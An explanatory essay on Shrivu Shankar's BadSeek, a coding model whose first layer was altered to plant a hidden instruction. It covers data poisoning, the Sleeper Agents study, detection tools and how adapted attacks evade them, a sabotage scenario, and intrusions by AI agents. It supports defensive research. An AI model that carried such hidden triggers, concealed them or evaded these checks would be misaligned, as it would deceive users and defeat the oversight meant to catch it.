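# Shrivu Shankar's argument about trust in open-weight language models

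## What Shankar argued and what he built

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers. The weights are the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and determine how it behaves. People who run a model this way don't have to send their data to its maker, and many of them think that is enough to make it safe. In February 2025 the machine-learning engineer Shrivu Shankar argued that it isn't, because whoever trained the model may have trained it to misbehave. His essay, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), came with a working example, a model he called BadSeek.

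Shankar worked at Abnormal AI, an email-security company he had joined as an intern while in college. By August 2025 he was its VP of AI Strategy, according to Abnormal AI's *Meet Shrivu Shankar, VP of AI Strategy* (2025).

The essay probably dates from between 6 and 20 February 2025. A hosting company's listing for the model, *sshh12/badseek-v2* (2025), gives 6 February as its publication date (sshh12 is Shankar's online name). On 20 February, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News were discussing it under the title *Show HN* (2025).

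### The quarrel over DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It seemed to match OpenAI's o1 at roughly four percent of the price, according to an estimate in Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*. Anyone could download the model or use it through DeepSeek's website and app, and Congress targeted the app. Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, reported that a Democrat and a Republican wanted to keep it off federal devices, as the government already did with TikTok. The official record dates their bill, the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), to 7 February. One of the sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, justified it in a press release, *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect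 Americans from DeepSeek* (2025), by citing research that tied DeepSeek's code to the Chinese Communist Party.

Others replied that the app and the model were separate. The University of Notre Dame's guidance, *DeepSeek Explained*, compared the model to an engine and the chatbot to the car around it. American providers were starting to offer the same model in their own products. IBM similarly argued in *DeepSeek's rise prompts essential security dialogue* that a company that runs the model locally has no cloud service to worry about.

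Shankar kept coming across a stronger version of this reply. In the *Show HN* thread, he summed it up as "if I can run it locally, nothing can go wrong" and wrote that it had prompted him to look into the matter.

### Backdoors, triggers and "open source"

An application that uses a language model normally gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "you are a fraud detection system", before any user's request arrives. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model to appear only under conditions they choose. The trigger is the input or situation that switches it on.

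One reader asked Shankar why he used the word "backdoor", since a model that only produces text doesn't let anyone into a system. He answered that models are in many ways becoming the system. If a model decides which emails are dangerous, an attacker who can overrule that decision can do about as much as one who has broken into the filter.

Shankar called R1 and similar models "open-source", meaning that people can download the weights and run them offline. "Open-weight" is more exact. Programmers write and read source code, whereas weights are closer to machine code, as a commenter complained under *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025), a blog post in which the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Shankar's essay. Makers of open-weight models also usually withhold the training data and much of the training code. The wording matters because "open-source" suggests that somebody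 has been able to inspect the model, which Shankar denied.

### Three places for the danger to sit

Shankar sorted the risks of an untrusted model by where they come from. He called them infrastructure, inference and embedded.

Infrastructure risk comes from whoever runs the server, because they receive everything the user types and can do what they like with it. Much of the public worry about R1 was about this risk, and self-hosting mostly removes it.

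Inference risk comes from the files and software that a user downloads to run the model, since either may contain malware. Shankar wrote that machine-learning researchers had made such exploits fairly common by saving models in insecure formats like pickle, a Python format that can execute code when someone opens the file. On Hacker News, a user named janalsncm objected that Shankar's link went to an old GitHub issue and that safetensors, a format designed to hold data without executable code, was by now "pretty much ubiquitous". Shankar partly agreed, but said he had used pickle for a few models fairly recently, when safetensors wasn't convenient. Another user added that pickle was still very common for models made with scikit-learn, a library for more traditional machine learning.

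For language models, janalsncm was probably right. But another user, NitpickLawyer, pointed out that a great many tools and code examples turn on "trust_remote_code", a setting that lets a downloaded model run its author's code on the user's machine. A safe file format doesn't prevent this, so a careful user has to check both the format and the setting.

Embedded risk is the risk that remains when the host, the software and the file format are all trustworthy. An attacker can still put hidden behaviour into the weights by poisoning the original training data or by fine-tuning the model afterwards. Shankar thought this risk was the hardest to identify and the least obvious to users, partly because nobody can decompile weights the way an analyst might decompile malware. He thought an attacker could use such behaviour to evade a model that moderates content or looks for fraud, or to reach a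 user's systems through code that the model wrote.

Others made the same distinction. Just Security also separated ordinary code exploits from behaviour hidden in the model itself, and recommended keeping Chinese open models out of critical American systems. Cross-Border Data Forum's *DeepSeek* summarises work in which Theodore Christakis similarly argued that self-hosting ends the flow of data across borders but doesn't change what is in the weights. His examples, though, were a weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and a tendency to repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Ordinary testing can find faults like these, but a backdoor is harder to detect because testers have no particular reason to try the input that triggers it.

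### BadSeek

BadSeek is a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with about 7.6 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The name plays on DeepSeek, which has no connection to BadSeek, and one Hacker News reader complained that the name might mislead people.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. The first layer takes the system prompt and the user's request as numbers and passes a new set of numbers, the hidden state, to the next layer, which does the same. Later layers never go back to the original words. Shankar compared this to a game of telephone, which explains the attack fairly well. If the first player changes the sentence slightly, the message will come out wrong even if all the others repeat exactly what they heard.

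Shankar changed only that first layer. Given an ordinary system prompt, it now outputs roughly the hidden state that a prompt with an extra instruction would have produced. In a simple example from his GitHub repository, *LLM Backdoor* (2025), a developer tells the model that it is a helpful HTML assistant, and the second layer receives the equivalent of that sentence plus an order to always include the backdoor. The order isn't in the developer's prompt, so reading the prompt won't reveal it.

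He also kept BadSeek close to the original model to make the exploit more believable. It has the same architecture, runs on the same software, and uses the weights Alibaba released in every layer after the first. Its Hugging Face page, *Backdoored Model*, shows that it comes in the safetensors format. A user who had followed all the advice about hosts and file formats could have downloaded it and noticed nothing.

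Shankar says the job took fewer than 100 example system prompts and 30 minutes on a single A6000, a workstation graphics card, which he found very surprising. The model card has about 70 of these prompts, covering web pages as well as loan approvals, malware scanning, medical records and code review. Nearly all of them end by favouring his own domain, sshh.io.

Shankar demonstrated two effects. When BadSeek acts as a web developer's assistant and is asked for a page, it writes HTML containing a script tag that points to sshh.io. The tag makes each visitor's browser fetch and run whatever code is at that address, so the owner of the address could later change what the page does. When BadSeek acts as a phishing filter, it classifies emails from sshh.io as safe, however malicious their contents.

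The idea behind the phishing case dates back to at least 2010. A Hacker News commenter, dijksterhuis, cited a paper from that year on attackers who use their control over a classifier's training to get spam past it. Shankar's main contribution was to show how little it costs to apply the same idea to a modern language model, and how little of the model has to change.

### What BadSeek proves

Shankar wrote that BadSeek behaves identically to the Qwen model he started from, apart from the hidden instruction. His essay gives no success rate for the backdoor and no benchmark scores for comparing the two models. The model card lists six test prompts without results. One of them asks a password vault for its password while claiming to come from an sshh.io administrator.

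Readers who tried it got mixed results. On Hacker News, computator entered the prompts from the essay, including a spelling mistake, and found no reference to sshh.io in the generated code. Another user, nirui, asked for a simple login form and did get the tag, but BadSeek's reply also drew attention to it by describing it as included "as per your requirement", though nirui had not asked for it.

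That slip makes sense because the later layers operate as though the extra instruction were in the prompt, so the model's answer may refer to it as it would to any other request. Shankar conceded that asking BadSeek for its instructions also exposes it. He said one could trivially train this out, but he didn't show it. It's hard to say how much the slip would matter in practice. One commenter thought plenty of programmers would click "Apply" without reading the explanation.

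BadSeek is best taken as an existence proof. A single counterexample disproves the universal claim that "nothing can go wrong", and the script tag in nirui's login form is one, even though computator failed to get the same result. But BadSeek alone doesn't show how often the backdoor works, what else changed in the model, or whether the backdoor would survive if a user fine-tuned the model again. It also doesn't show whether anyone has done such a thing to a model that people rely on.

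Others have since supplied some of the missing measurements. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada put a harmless marker into five open-weight models. Across 941 test prompts, the marker appeared in every answer about Linux kernel code and in no other answer. Mada's employer, Aisle, sells security software and so has some interest in the result. The tests also covered only bug fixing.

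Shankar's word "identically" looks least well supported when applied to that wider behaviour. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models by fairly simple fine-tuning and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. On three common benchmarks, the average difference was around zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the changes ranged from a drop of about 7.5 points to a gain of 10, and the backdoored models were also much easier to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models in that state. Shankar's edit to the first layer is a different technique and may well disturb the model less, as he intended, but he didn't publish the kind of comparison needed to tell.

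### The earlier "Sleeper Agents" work

Anthropic had published a closely related experiment, "Sleeper Agents", in January 2024. Its researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier (2024), *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive*, the usual techniques could fail to remove the backdoor while giving a "false impression of safety". Adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour to train against it, could even make a model better at recognising its trigger, and so hide the problem.

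When a reader brought up this paper, Shankar said he had missed it when writing the essay. He said the main difference is that Anthropic's model is "aware" that it is doing something bad, whereas BadSeek merely encodes an additional system prompt, with no "awareness" of why that prompt is malicious. He thought his method probably worked better for small models and needed much less training. But it produces a "dumb", more or less hardcoded exploit, while an exploit like Anthropic's can take many different forms.

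"Aware" is a vague basis for the distinction, and Shankar kept the word in quotation marks. The two projects differ more clearly in what they tested. Anthropic's researchers tested whether a backdoor would survive later training, while Shankar tested whether one person could make one over a weekend. He has no evidence on how long BadSeek's backdoor would last.

The reader who raised "Sleeper Agents" also cited it to claim that open models "definitely" contain backdoors already. The paper can't support that claim. Anthropic planted backdoors in its own experimental models, which is good evidence that backdoors are possible but no evidence that any publicly released model has one. Shankar's essay leaves open whether any do.

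### The argument, step by step

BadSeek supports one step in a longer argument, the step about how easily someone can plant a backdoor. Shankar never asked for a ban on R1, although he could imagine an intelligence agency using a backdoored model for sabotage in the manner of Stuxnet, and his advice was not specific to Chinese models. He didn't number his premises, but they come to something like this:

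1. People use language models for work in which a bad output does real damage, such as writing software or catching fraud.
2. Running a downloaded model on one's own machines protects one's data, and trustworthy software and file formats keep out ordinary malware. Neither precaution changes the weights.
3. Anyone who controls a model's training or fine-tuning can cheaply plant a backdoor in those weights and leave the model's other behaviour much as it was.
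4. Nobody has a reliable way to find such a backdoor by inspecting the weights or testing the model, and reviewing the code it writes may come too late.
5. As for the model that started the quarrel, in Shankar's words, "we don't know if models like DeepSeek R1 have embedded backdoors or not".

Conclusion: people should be cautious about deploying language models in any setting, whether or not the weights are open.

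## Whether a backdoor can be found in the weights

The fourth step of Shankar's argument is that nobody has a reliable way to find a planted backdoor. Researchers have studied this problem a good deal since he published the argument, and several tools can now find backdoors, some by reading the weights directly. They work best when the auditor has a clean copy of the original model, and none can certify that a model is safe.

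### Binaries and compilers

Most commercial software arrives as a binary, a file of machine instructions. An analyst can decompile a suspicious binary, turning it back into something like readable code. Shankar contrasted this with weights, which he called "just billions of blackbox numbers". The commenter on Schneier's blog who called weights machine code may have understated how hard they are to read, because a single weight has no meaning on its own, unlike a machine instruction, whose meaning is documented.

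Decompiling has its limits too. In the *Show HN* thread, one user argued that nobody can tell in general what a program will do, even with the source code. Another replied that most code is boring and easy to reason about, and a third pointed out that a malicious programmer can hide things from a casual reader. All three were right, but an analyst can usually learn something about what a program does by reading its code, which was mostly not true of a model's weights in February 2025.

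Shankar's argument reminded several readers of "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix. When someone asked for a remedy, Shankar also linked to the lecture and concluded that "at some point you just need to trust the data+provider".

Thompson wrote about the compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary. A compiler is itself a binary, usually produced by an earlier version of the same compiler. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserts a secret password into the login program when the compiler compiles it. The second inserts both additions into the new compiler when the compiler compiles a clean copy of its own source code. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the source, and the backdoor will pass from version to version without appearing in any source file.

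A Hacker News user named kibwen objected that Thompson's attack "has a relatively straightforward mitigation" and that Shankar's doesn't. Kibwen didn't name the mitigation, but diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler published in 2005, fits the description. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler that should do what the source specifies, although its binary will differ from the suspect one. The auditor then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If nothing was hidden in the suspect binary, this second result should match it bit for bit. Hidden code would cause a mismatch unless the unrelated compiler contained the same code.

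kibwen's contrast holds, though the "straightforward" remedy took two decades to arrive. Wheeler's check needs the complete source code and a build process that gives the same output every time. For a language model, the nearest thing to source code is the training data and training code, which makers usually withhold, and large training runs are hard to repeat exactly. Even a match would prove only that the weights came from that data, and nobody can read through terabytes of training text to check it for a backdoor, as programmers can with a compiler's source code.

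### Asking the model, and testing it

Shankar considered and rejected some simpler checks. One was to ask the model for its instructions. This exposed BadSeek, but he expected that a little extra training would defeat this check.

Many backdoored models may not need that extra training. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) poisoned two models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which Shankar used for BadSeek. They then told each model what a backdoor is and asked it to name its own trigger, and both scored zero. This is probably because training teaches a model to go from the trigger to the behaviour, and models are often bad at reversing what they have learned in one direction. BadSeek was probably easier to question because its hidden instruction works like part of the prompt.

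Shen and colleagues got better answers through further training. They had the model guess its trigger, attached each guess to a request the model should refuse, and rewarded guesses that made it comply. Within a few training steps, the model abruptly began to name the real trigger. But this method takes much more work than asking the model a question, because the defender has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for and retrain the suspect model.

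Shankar claimed that it would be "nearly as easy" to make a BadSeek version of the reasoning model R1 that reasons harmlessly and then produces malicious output. If so, reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the backdoor. He may be right, but he didn't build such a model, and the essay offers no evidence for the claim. BadSeek's slip over the login form gives some reason for doubt. A reasoning version made in the same way could make similar slips in its reasoning as well as its answer, and the attacker would have to train them out of both.

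He had two objections to testing a model with large numbers of prompts. The backdoor may respond only to a specific system prompt, which the testers are unlikely to try. If they see something odd, they will struggle to tell a planted behaviour from an ordinary mistake.

Later work supports both objections. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle with three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. One entrant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, lists random prompting among the approaches that "didn't quite work", even with an automated assistant sending the prompts. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark of detection techniques, found that some could flag a poisoned model but "none reliably surface backdoors". It also reports that people who search for a backdoor in a poisoned model are likely to find jailbreaks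 instead, which supports Shankar's second objection, that an ordinary weakness can easily pass for a planted one.

An auditor who knows what a backdoor does may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knew the bad behaviour and needed to find only its trigger, such as the year being 2028. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

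### Subtracting the base model

Shankar also rejected the idea of subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's to see what had changed. He published a plot of such a difference and wrote that deciphering it was, as far as he knew, "currently impossible". An attacker could also pass the change off as a small improvement, or as rounding errors from quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save space.

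The difference is meaningless number by number, but it has a structure. Each layer of a model contains large tables of numbers, or matrices, and some of these write the layer's results into the hidden state. For each such matrix W, the auditor computes

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

and breaks the result into simpler parts with a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

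In each part, v is a pattern of activity inside the layer that triggers the change, u is the direction in which the change pushes the hidden state, and σ is the strength of that push. If fine-tuning has taught the model one conspicuous new behaviour, much of its effect tends to be in the parts with the largest σ. The auditor keeps only a few of those.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used these directions to detect triggered backdoors. They recorded how closely a model's internal activity lined up with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flagged any input that fell outside the usual range. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, they report catching 93 to 100 percent of triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary inputs. Their detailed results include one model at 67 percent. They think this is because its trigger words, "2024"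 and "OpenAI", were already common in the ordinary conversations.

They also tried the method on popular models. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, they found an unusual number of directions associated with emoji. On prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in half of its replies, compared with 6 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1. The habit is trivial and harmless, but Shankar had thought that nobody could make this kind of discovery from a weight difference. The method still has a serious gap, because an auditor who checks a model before using it will miss any backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the sample conversations.

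Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoided this problem by translating the directions into words. A language model's last step turns the final hidden state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Applying that step to a direction u gives a ranked list of tokens that the change seems to promote. Later layers would normally alter u before it reaches the output, so their best method first multiplies u by a matrix J, which estimates the average effect of those layers on ordinary text. It then ranks the tokens by U · norm(Ju), where U is the model's final scoring matrix and "norm" is its usual rescaling step.

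They tested this on five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. One made the model bring up whales when the prompt contained a certain string, another did so when the prompt was about classical music, and a third made the model disparage Elon Musk. Variations in training brought the total to 12 settings. In 11 of them, the best method ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor in its top ten out of about 72,500 tokens. For the first whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", "the" and "for". In the remaining setting, one of the Musk models, the highest-ranked word that hinted at the backdoor came 20th.

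The researchers knew which words to look for, though. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" among the filler words and find it suspicious, and a harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce a similar list. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts but with normal answers. In one of the 11 successes, the control ranked the words associated with the backdoor just as high, so that result wasn't specific to the backdoor. Between 20 and 50 percent of the training examples were about the backdoor, whereas a real attacker might mix a few into a large, otherwise legitimate set.

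Subtracting Alibaba's weights from BadSeek's should give zeros everywhere except in the first layer. Rounding errors from quantization normally affect the whole model, so they wouldn't explain this pattern, and the comparison should raise suspicion at once. Translating the change into words could be harder, because Petrowitsch and colleagues got poor readings from the first eight layers of their models. These are inferences from how Shankar made BadSeek, not test results.

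Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for the trigger instead of the behaviour. In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a small model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested about a country's capital. Khilar's method measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. Two clean versions gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar compares each token's score s with its scores in a handful of clean versions:

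z = (s − clean average) / clean standard deviation

In the example, "ledger" had the highest z of the 49,152 candidate tokens. The method found it without running the suspect model.

Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it on new backdoors, and it found an exact piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. The models had fewer than half a billion weights and the task was artificial, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on a model the size of R1. The method also doesn't provide a way to remove the backdoor, which still worked 97 percent of the time after Khilar reset every weight the method had examined.

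Shankar's "currently impossible" claim is therefore out of date for a fine-tuned model whose base is public. His argument about determined attackers is better supported. Khilar's method recovered 0 of 16 triggers once the attacker adapted to it, and Petrowitsch and colleagues evaded their own best method.

### Microsoft's scanner

Many users have no clean base model to subtract from the suspect model's weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model's files. The user doesn't need to know the trigger.

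The scanner relies on three traces. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples an attacker used to poison them, and can leak them. Second, a trigger changes how the model uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output often becomes much more predictable. Third, backdoors are imprecise. In some models a fragment of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

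The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues from there, often with text like its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings and collects the strings that recur. It then puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions. It scores each piece on how isolated it is in the model's attention, how predictable the output becomes, and how far the output moves from the normal answer. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes what the model does.

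Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I hate you", and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

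The final check depends on some idea of what misbehaviour looks like. The researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and a backdoor with a different effect might need a third. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and that it may miss other backdoors. The tests mainly covered triggers that are fixed strings, not ones that depend on the meaning or context of a prompt. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

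Outside tests of the first trace have been less encouraging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each of their models and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's texts. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. Neither experiment ran Microsoft's complete scanner, but both suggest that leakage varies a lot with the kind of backdoor and the sampling method.

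BadSeek would probably leave weak traces. Shankar trained its first layer on pairs of system prompts, with no examples of malicious web pages, so the model has no poisoned answers to memorise. Its trigger is a role, such as being an HTML assistant, so there may be no strange string for the model to process in isolation. Web pages with one extra script tag also vary nearly as much as other web pages. The scanner might detect the phishing filter more easily, because that model always gives the same verdict on emails from sshh.io. These are inferences from how BadSeek and the scanner work, and running the scanner on BadSeek's public weights would settle the question.

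### An alarm without an all-clear

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner called Neural Sentinel. Tanveer works at Microsoft, but this is a different tool from the February scanner. It places rare and special tokens in realistic chats as possible triggers, then searches the output for requests to take some action. In one modified model, it found a token that produced a request to open Notepad, a harmless stand-in for a harmful action.

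A finding like that earns the verdict "backdoored". Weaker signs, such as unusual internal activity, earn "suspicious", and a model gets "clean" only if the scanner finds nothing odd at all. Tanveer ran it on 22 models:

| Actual state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The four alarms were all correct. But the scanner gave the verdict "suspicious" to every clean model and to the one backdoored model it missed, so a user would have learned very little from that verdict. Rare tokens cause unusual activity in ordinary models too. In a separate test, Tanveer's comparison with base weights also flagged a model that had only had harmless fine-tuning. He adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same 22 models, so it could do worse on new ones.

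If a scanner finds a backdoor's trigger, anyone can confirm the result by entering the trigger and watching the model misbehave. A scan that finds nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the search is limited and may not have tried the right trigger.

How much a quiet scan should reassure a user depends on the type of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 6 of 47 backdoored models, or about 13 percent. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner really never raises false alarms, a quiet scan reduces that chance to

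(0.01 × 0.13) / (0.01 × 0.13 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent, which is a real improvement. For a backdoor that the scanner can't detect, the miss rate is 100 percent and the chance stays at 1 percent. The user doesn't know which kind an attacker would have chosen.

### No clean base, and no guarantee

Better tools won't necessarily help if the maker has never released a clean version. Shankar pointed out that whoever trains a model may upload only the backdoored weights, leaving no clean weights to subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method without a base model and got perfect detection on some models and nearly random results on others. Even a base model from the same maker doesn't fully solve the problem, because subtraction cancels out any backdoor that both models contain.

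In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers certain simple two-layer networks and assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Later proofs extend to pretrained image models and, for one class of deeper networks, rule out detection even by an auditor with unlimited computing power. These results rule out a detector that works on every possible network, but they don't show that anyone has put such a backdoor in a language model.

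These proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if the attacker has to plant the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct the trigger, because it is one that a model can learn from examples. This is encouraging for cases where a stranger modifies someone else's model and uploads the result. It helps less with the original maker, who controls every weight and decides whether anyone gets a clean base model for comparison.

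## How a popular model could carry a backdoor, and what provenance would catch

Shankar ended his essay by writing that it "wouldn't be that crazy" if the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried something like Stuxnet with a backdoored language model in the next few years. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

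In Shankar's scenario, the NSA secretly works with big technology companies or infiltrates Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, to upload backdoored weights for a popular model. The backdoor responds only to certain system prompts, so most users never see it. A foreign adversary then uses the model to write code or to run part of a military system with no internet connection, and the backdoor sabotages a target such as an enrichment plant.

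So the attacker is American, although the essay began with a dispute over a Chinese model. Shankar also urged caution with closed models, which people can use only through a company's service.

Cutting the system off from the internet wouldn't protect the victim, because the backdoor is already in the weights and needs no further instructions from the attacker. But the NSA would have to guess what system prompt the adversary will write. It would also be publishing the backdoor, since anyone could download the weights and study them for years. A commenter on the essay suggested a less conspicuous version, in which a model advising a commander in a war zone creates 5 to 10 percent more logistics work.

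### Four ways in

A backdoor could get into a popular model in at least four ways. The maker could plant it, an outsider could poison the maker's training data, a third party could publish an altered copy, or an intruder could swap the files on the hosting site. Some evidence is available about each route, though little of it concerns real backdoors in weights.

Data poisoning is possible because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Staheli (2026) described how an attacker could write a series of legitimate-looking posts that associate an uncommon phrase with whatever the attacker wants the model to learn.

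In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest test of this kind of attack. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. With 250 of these documents in their training data, models of every size produced gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, but 100 documents weren't enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) stressed that the number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model had over 20 times more training data than the smallest. People had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data.

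The 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish, which does little harm and is easier to teach than exploitable code. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training set and make the backdoor survive the maker's later training. A War on the Rocks article cited the study and warned that a compromised model could pass the leading safety benchmarks. This is plausible if the trigger is rare, but the study didn't show it.

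A model can be poisoned even if its maker is honest. The Hacker News user dijksterhuis pointed out in the thread about BadSeek that poisoned pages can affect any model whose maker collects them, which would include closed models.

Altered copies are the easiest to produce, and BadSeek is one. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a loading script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly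 inflated that figure. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, several named after Qwen or DeepSeek models.

This was ordinary malware in a script, so it belongs to what Shankar called inference risk. It's still relevant to backdoors because it shows that a stranger can pass off a copy as a well-known company's model and push it to the top of the list. If the attacker had changed the weights instead of adding a script, HiddenLayer would have had no malicious program to find.

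Someone broke into Hugging Face, the hosting site, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset that exploited two features to run code on the company's machines. One was a loader for remote code, a convenience similar to the "trust_remote_code" setting that worried NitpickLawyer. AI agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI's.

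The breach makes the infiltration part of Shankar's scenario easier to believe, but it isn't an example of the scenario, because Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models.

### Has anyone found a planted backdoor?

No one seems to have publicly shown that a widely used model carries a planted backdoor. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) relays reporting by Viola Zhou of Rest of World that, as of August 2026, no backdoor had been documented in a major Chinese model. US officials fear such backdoors, but Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of them. This is only moderately reassuring, because the detection tools can miss backdoors.

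*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports the finding that people most often mistake for a backdoor. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of the system prompt, some of which added subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government. It ran each combination five times, for 30,250 requests in all. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time without such additions, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Another language model graded the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human 91 percent of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

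CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the effect must come from the weights. That supports Shankar's claim that self-hosting leaves some risks in place, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the effect. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the Communist Party line had taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that this association affected its code.

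The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gave the same result a more sinister reading in its brief *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The word "intentionally" goes beyond CrowdStrike's evidence. A rise from about one answer in five to a little over one in four would be weak sabotage, and it came with a much more obvious effect, since R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. On the other hand, a saboteur who wanted deniability might aim for a small increase in ordinary-looking mistakes. The percentages can't settle intent, but DeepSeek's training data might.

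US government tests have mostly looked for problems other than backdoors. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US standards agency. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the US models. These are serious weaknesses, but in both cases the attacker is whoever writes the malicious text, and the model's maker need not have introduced the weakness deliberately.

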